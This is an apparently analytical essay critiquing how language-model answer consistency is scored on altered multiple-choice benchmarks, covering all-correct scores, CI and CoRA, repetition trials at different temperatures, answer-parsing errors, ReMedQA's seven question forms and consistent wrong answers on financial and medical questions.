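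All-correct scores, and the CI and CoRA values that depend on them, are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of forms. The number of forms can vary even within one benchmark. Under the IBM rules, a two-option TruthfulQA question has eight forms and a 12-option question has 68. The model with 99% accuracy on each form would get full marks on 92% of the two-option questions but only 50% of the 12-option questions.

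A model's errors on different forms of the same question are correlated. GPT-4o averaged 90% on MedQA. If it had that chance of answering each form correctly, independently of the others, it would get all 26 forms right on about 6% of the questions, but it did so on 73%. Its errors must be concentrated in a minority of questions, as one would expect if it learned some answers better than others.

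In the ten-form analysis, CoRA rose to 0.77 for GPT-4o, 0.37 for MedLlama3 and 0.48 for BioMedical Llama3, and stayed at 0.28 for BioMistral. Cavalin and colleagues suspect that a smaller set weakens the test and call for further investigation. The scoring method already explains the direction of the change, because removing forms can turn a failed item into an all-correct one but never the reverse, so the all-correct score can only rise or stay the same.

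They also checked whether their results depend on the particular set of variants. They ran 10,000 evaluations, each using 100 variants drawn at random from the 26, with repeats allowed. The scores hardly changed, and they conclude that their way of making variants is relatively robust. But each variant had a 98% chance of appearing in any given evaluation, and about six evaluations in ten included all 26. An all-correct score can't change much when the set of variants is nearly the same each time. Drawing ten variants at a time, or making new shuffles, would be a more demanding test.

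The score also depends on which questions were chosen, which neither check covers. A tester can estimate this effect by resampling the questions, keeping each one together with all its variants. For GPT-4o's all-correct score of 0.73 on 1,273 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points.

BMCA is most useful when reported at several thresholds. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B got at least 90% of the forms right on 32% of items, but all of them right on only 7%. These items have 20 or 26 forms, so the model missed one or two forms on a quarter of the items. These errors may be concentrated in one kind of variant or scattered across several, which would call for different remedies, but Cavalin and colleagues don't break the results down by variant. On CoRA, which uses only the 7% figure, Llama scored 0.25, compared with 0.65 for IBM's own Granite 3.0 8B. Their plain accuracies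 were 0.72 and 0.82.

### Why the consistency index favors weak models

CI is 1 minus the drop from a model's accuracy on the original questions (MCQA) to its all-correct score. The drop can't exceed MCQA, so CI can't fall below 1 − MCQA. Random guessing among five options gives an MCQA of 0.20, an all-correct score close to zero and a CI of about 0.80, which is higher than the CI of every model in the IBM table except GPT-4o.

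The same effect explains why BioMistral has a CI of 0.73 and MedLlama3 only 0.44. BioMistral's all-correct score is 29% of its MCQA score (0.11/0.38) and MedLlama3's is 24% (0.18/0.74), compared with 86% for GPT-4o. BioMistral and MedLlama3 lost similar shares of their correct answers, but BioMistral lost fewer in total because it started with fewer.

Granite's results on two benchmarks are even harder to reconcile with the index. Granite kept 58% of its correct answers on MMLU and 26% on TruthfulQA, but its CI was 0.73 on MMLU and 0.75 on TruthfulQA. The benchmarks have different numbers of forms, which accounts for some of the difference in correct answers kept, but CI should also have been lower on TruthfulQA and was slightly higher.

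CoRA has the same problem, because a higher MCQA raises one of its factors and lowers the other. The second effect is stronger once MCQA exceeds (1 + BMCA(1.0))/2, which is 0.59 for MedLlama3. If MedLlama3 got another 15% of the original questions wrong, all of which it already failed in some other form, its MCQA would drop from 0.74 to 0.59, but its CoRA would rise from 0.32 to about 0.35.

It's clearer to report MCQA and the all-correct score side by side, along with the number of forms. The share of correct answers kept is a reasonable summary of the two, but some of a weak model's correct answers on the originals were lucky guesses, which it would have lost even if the tester had asked the same questions again.

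### Asking the same question again

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each question ten times without changing it, and called the answers consistent if at least nine of the ten were the same. They did this at three settings of temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero, a model should always pick the most likely token.

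On MMLU-Redux, the base model Llama-3-8B was consistent on 53% of questions at temperature 0.3, 25% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 98%, 96% and 94% at the same temperatures. A tester who gave altered questions to the smaller model at temperature 1.0 would find it inconsistent on nearly every item, even if the alterations had no effect.

The study also includes the three small medical models from the IBM test, with the same 1,273 MedQA questions. The next table shows both sets of results. The second column gives the share of questions the model answered both consistently and correctly over ten repeats at temperature 0.3.

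| Model | Original right | Right when repeated | All 26 forms right | Last column as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama3 | 74% | 71% | 18% | 25% |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 73% | 66% | 31% | 47% |
| BioMistral | 38% | 25% | 11% | 44% |

MedLlama3 gave steady answers when the question stayed the same, so almost all of its fall to 18% comes from the alterations. BioMistral lost about as much between the first and second columns as between the second and third, so roughly half of its apparent sensitivity to the options is ordinary variation between runs.

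This comparison is approximate because nine out of ten is an easier standard than 26 out of 26, and because Cavalin and colleagues don't give the temperature of their test. The settings were probably similar, since the models' average accuracies at temperature 0.3 match the MCQA scores to within about a point, while BioMistral's average accuracy at 0.7 is five points lower.

A tester can avoid both problems by asking the original question as many times as there are variants, with the same prompt and settings, and scoring the repeats the same way. The difference between the two all-correct scores is a fair estimate of the alterations' effect. This doubles the number of questions the model must answer, but a smaller sample of repeats would be enough for a model that gives the same answer 98% of the time.

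A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently. At temperature 0.7, BioMistral was consistent on 34% of the MedQA questions, but only 20% of those answers were right, the same rate as guessing. Its accuracy over all questions was 33%. Many of the consistent answers may have come from a bias toward a certain letter.

The original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA did even worse. At temperature 0.3 it was consistent on 20% of the questions, about 250, and almost none of those answers were right. If it had always chosen the same letter, it would have got about 50 of them right, so it is more likely that the program couldn't read those replies as valid letters.

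### Errors in reading the answer

A scoring program that misreads replies can make a consistent model look inconsistent. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave small open models the same questions with five different prompts and scored each multiple-choice reply by its first character. One prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, so replies tended to begin with words such as "Let" or "First", and the program marked those replies wrong whatever their final answer.

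On ARC-Challenge, this prompt cut the apparent accuracy of the five main models by 72% to 88%. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 89.7% with the other prompts and 10.4% with this one. Karmakar and Chatterjee then added "Final answer:" to the same replies and had the model write a single letter, which brought Qwen's accuracy back up to 89.6%. Searching the replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" also recovered most of the loss for the five models, although it worked less well for Qwen, whose replies sometimes got stuck repeating text.

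All-correct scores are especially vulnerable to this kind of error. Under first-character scoring, Qwen could have got all five prompts right on at most 10.4% of the questions, however consistent its answers were. One unreadable form out of 26 would lower the IBM test's score just as severely, while the MCQA+ score would fall by less than four points. Before calling a model inconsistent, a tester should check accuracy on each form separately and read some of the replies from any form that stands out.

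### ReMedQA and the weight of one hard form

ReMedQA presents each medical question in seven forms:

- the standard question with options A to D
- the correct option moved to position D
- no labels, so that the model has to write out the option
- Roman numerals instead of letters
- an instruction to select the three incorrect options
- "None of the provided options" in place of the correct answer
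- an open question with no options

The open form needs an extra step to match each free answer to one of the original options. Cocchieri and colleagues used the open model Qwen3-32B, which agreed with human annotators on 95.5% of a sample of 300. When no option clearly matched, a second model judged whether the answer was medically valid anyway. A medical expert reviewed 200 of these cases and found about 81% of the judgements fully correct.

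The questions come from MedQA, MedMCQA and six medical subjects in MMLU. The table gives averages over the three sources, in percent, for nine of the 11 models.

| Model | Average accuracy over the seven forms | Accuracy on the NOTA form | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4 | 64.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 63.5 | 54.1 | 61.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0 | 55.2 | 45.6 | 50.7 |
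| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.0 | 54.4 | 43.4 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2 | 42.0 | 35.8 | 39.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 57.1 | 36.0 | 14.8 | 20.0 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 58.0 | 29.4 | 12.9 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.6 | 15.0 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.2 |

GPT-5-mini, the best of them, got all seven forms right on 58% of the questions. An all-correct score can't be higher than the accuracy on the hardest form, which here is the NOTA form, where the marked answer is doubtful for many questions. GPT-5-mini failed the NOTA form on 36% of the questions and at least one form on 42%, so it passed the NOTA form but failed another on only 6%. The all-correct score may therefore make the model look less reliable on medical questions than it is.

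Leaving out the NOTA form changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Cocchieri and colleagues report that Gemini-2.5-Flash then overtakes GPT-OSS-120B, and Llama-3.3-70B overtakes GPT-OSS-20B. In the main results, two of the three medically trained models had a lower ReAcc than the general models they came from, and the researchers conclude that medical training brings no gain in robustness. Without the NOTA form, the medically trained models consistently beat their general counterparts. The researchers suggest that medical training may teach a model to assume that one of the options is correct. This explanation fits the results, but their conclusion about medical training then depends on a single form.

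With Roman numerals, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 80.8%, and the two GPT-OSS models each lost about five points. The other eight models, some of them much weaker, each lost about a point at most. This could reflect a problem with reading the models' answers or a real difficulty that OpenAI's models share. Cocchieri and colleagues don't discuss the pattern.

Some of the disagreement between forms must also be run-to-run variation, because the researchers ran each form once and left the reasoning models at their default temperature. To save money, they limited how much GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash could reason, so the scores may understate what those models can do.

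An all-correct score treats one wrong answer across the seven forms of a question the same as three or four. When a model gave exactly two different answers to a question, the split was most often six to one. This strictness does help filter out answers based on clues in the options. When GPT-5-mini saw only the options of the MedQA questions, it chose the correct answer 44.1% of the time in the standard format but was right in every form on just 1.9% of the questions. The NOTA form again accounted for most of the filtering, since a model can hardly tell that the right answer is missing if it hasn't seen the question.

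### Answers that are consistent and wrong

Even a perfect measure of consistency would leave open whether the answers are right. In their tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, Zhang and colleagues found that 60% of the wrong answers were consistent. For each type of alteration, they compared the original answer with the answers to three variants and scored the agreement as

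1 − *H*/log *n*

where *n* is the number of answers and *H* is their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Four identical answers score 1 and four different ones score 0. Zhang and colleagues call an answer consistent if the score is at least 0.8.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

An inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign. Keeping only the consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% while retaining nine answers in ten. Most of the errors would remain, however, because strong models answer consistently nearly all the time.

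Zhang and colleagues present two further results as evidence that these errors are deeply rooted. The rate of consistent errors hardly changes when they raise the threshold from 0.6 to 1.0, and 77.7% of the consistent errors are identical across all the variants. For multiple-choice questions, both results are largely due to the scoring formula. If three of the four answers agree, the score is 0.59, so any threshold from 0.6 to 1.0 requires all four to agree. As expected, the errors they call consistent under reordered options, new labels and reworded distractors were identical in 100% of cases.

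The 60% figure doesn't depend on this, but it is based on fewer questions than the table suggests. The 23,170 results come from 800 questions, each used many times with different alterations and models, so a few dozen hard questions could account for a large part of the errors.

A second model would catch fewer of these errors than it would if the two models' errors were independent. Of the 4,264 cases that both models answered, both were wrong on 282, and both were consistently wrong on 159 of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong together only about 45 times. Hard questions or similar training could explain the overlap. Mistakes in the answer key could too, since two models that know the right answer will both be marked wrong every time. Zhang and colleagues chose questions from professional examinations to reduce the risk of such mistakes. An expert review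 of the shared errors would show how many are due to a wrong key.

They recommend measuring the rate of consistent errors on a small labelled sample before trusting agreement in a new field. A tester with an answer key for the whole benchmark needs no extra labels and can report this rate as ReCon minus ReAcc. For GPT-5-mini in ReMedQA, the difference is 4.8 points.

### Are more consistent models safer?

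*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* examines whether consistency is linked to harmful mistakes. Unlike the scores above, its measure has a model produce something to given instructions and then judge its own work in a separate prompt. In one of the 12 tests, the model edits a question to make "none of the above" (NOTA) correct and then answers the edited question.

A model can fail that test by writing an invalid question or by answering a valid one incorrectly. Suppose one model writes valid questions 60% of the time and always solves valid ones, while another always writes valid questions but solves only 60% of them. If the first never chooses "none of the above" when it's wrong, both score 60%. Having each model answer the other's questions would distinguish them, because the first would solve every question the second wrote.

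The researchers compared ten models' scores on the 12 tests with how often each model repeated known clinical mistakes. The mistakes came from a collection of physician-confirmed errors that language models had made in medical conversations. After adjusting for accuracy on MedQA, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. The estimated effect is modest. A model that scores 0.1 higher on consistency has about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake, which would raise a 50% chance to 53%.

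With a *p*-value of 0.036 and only ten models, this is weak evidence. The link also shrinks substantially when one test is left out, in which a model gives a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then has to recognize that the reasoning is incomplete. In most of the tests the consistent reply is "yes", so a model that tends to approve of whatever it reads will score well. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this tendency from consistency. A model that approves too easily might also be more prone to clinical mistakes, which would produce the link even if consistency itself had no effect.

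The link disappears within each model. A model was no more likely to repeat mistakes about the medical concepts on which it was most consistent than about the others (*p* = 0.66). If consistency itself led to mistakes, one would expect some sign of the link within models. The difference between models more likely reflects something else about how developers trained them.

Only two of the 12 tests alter a multiple-choice question and check which option the model then picks, so the result is weak evidence about models that keep choosing Jupiter when the options change. The financial questions are closer to that case, and consistent answers to them were right far more often.
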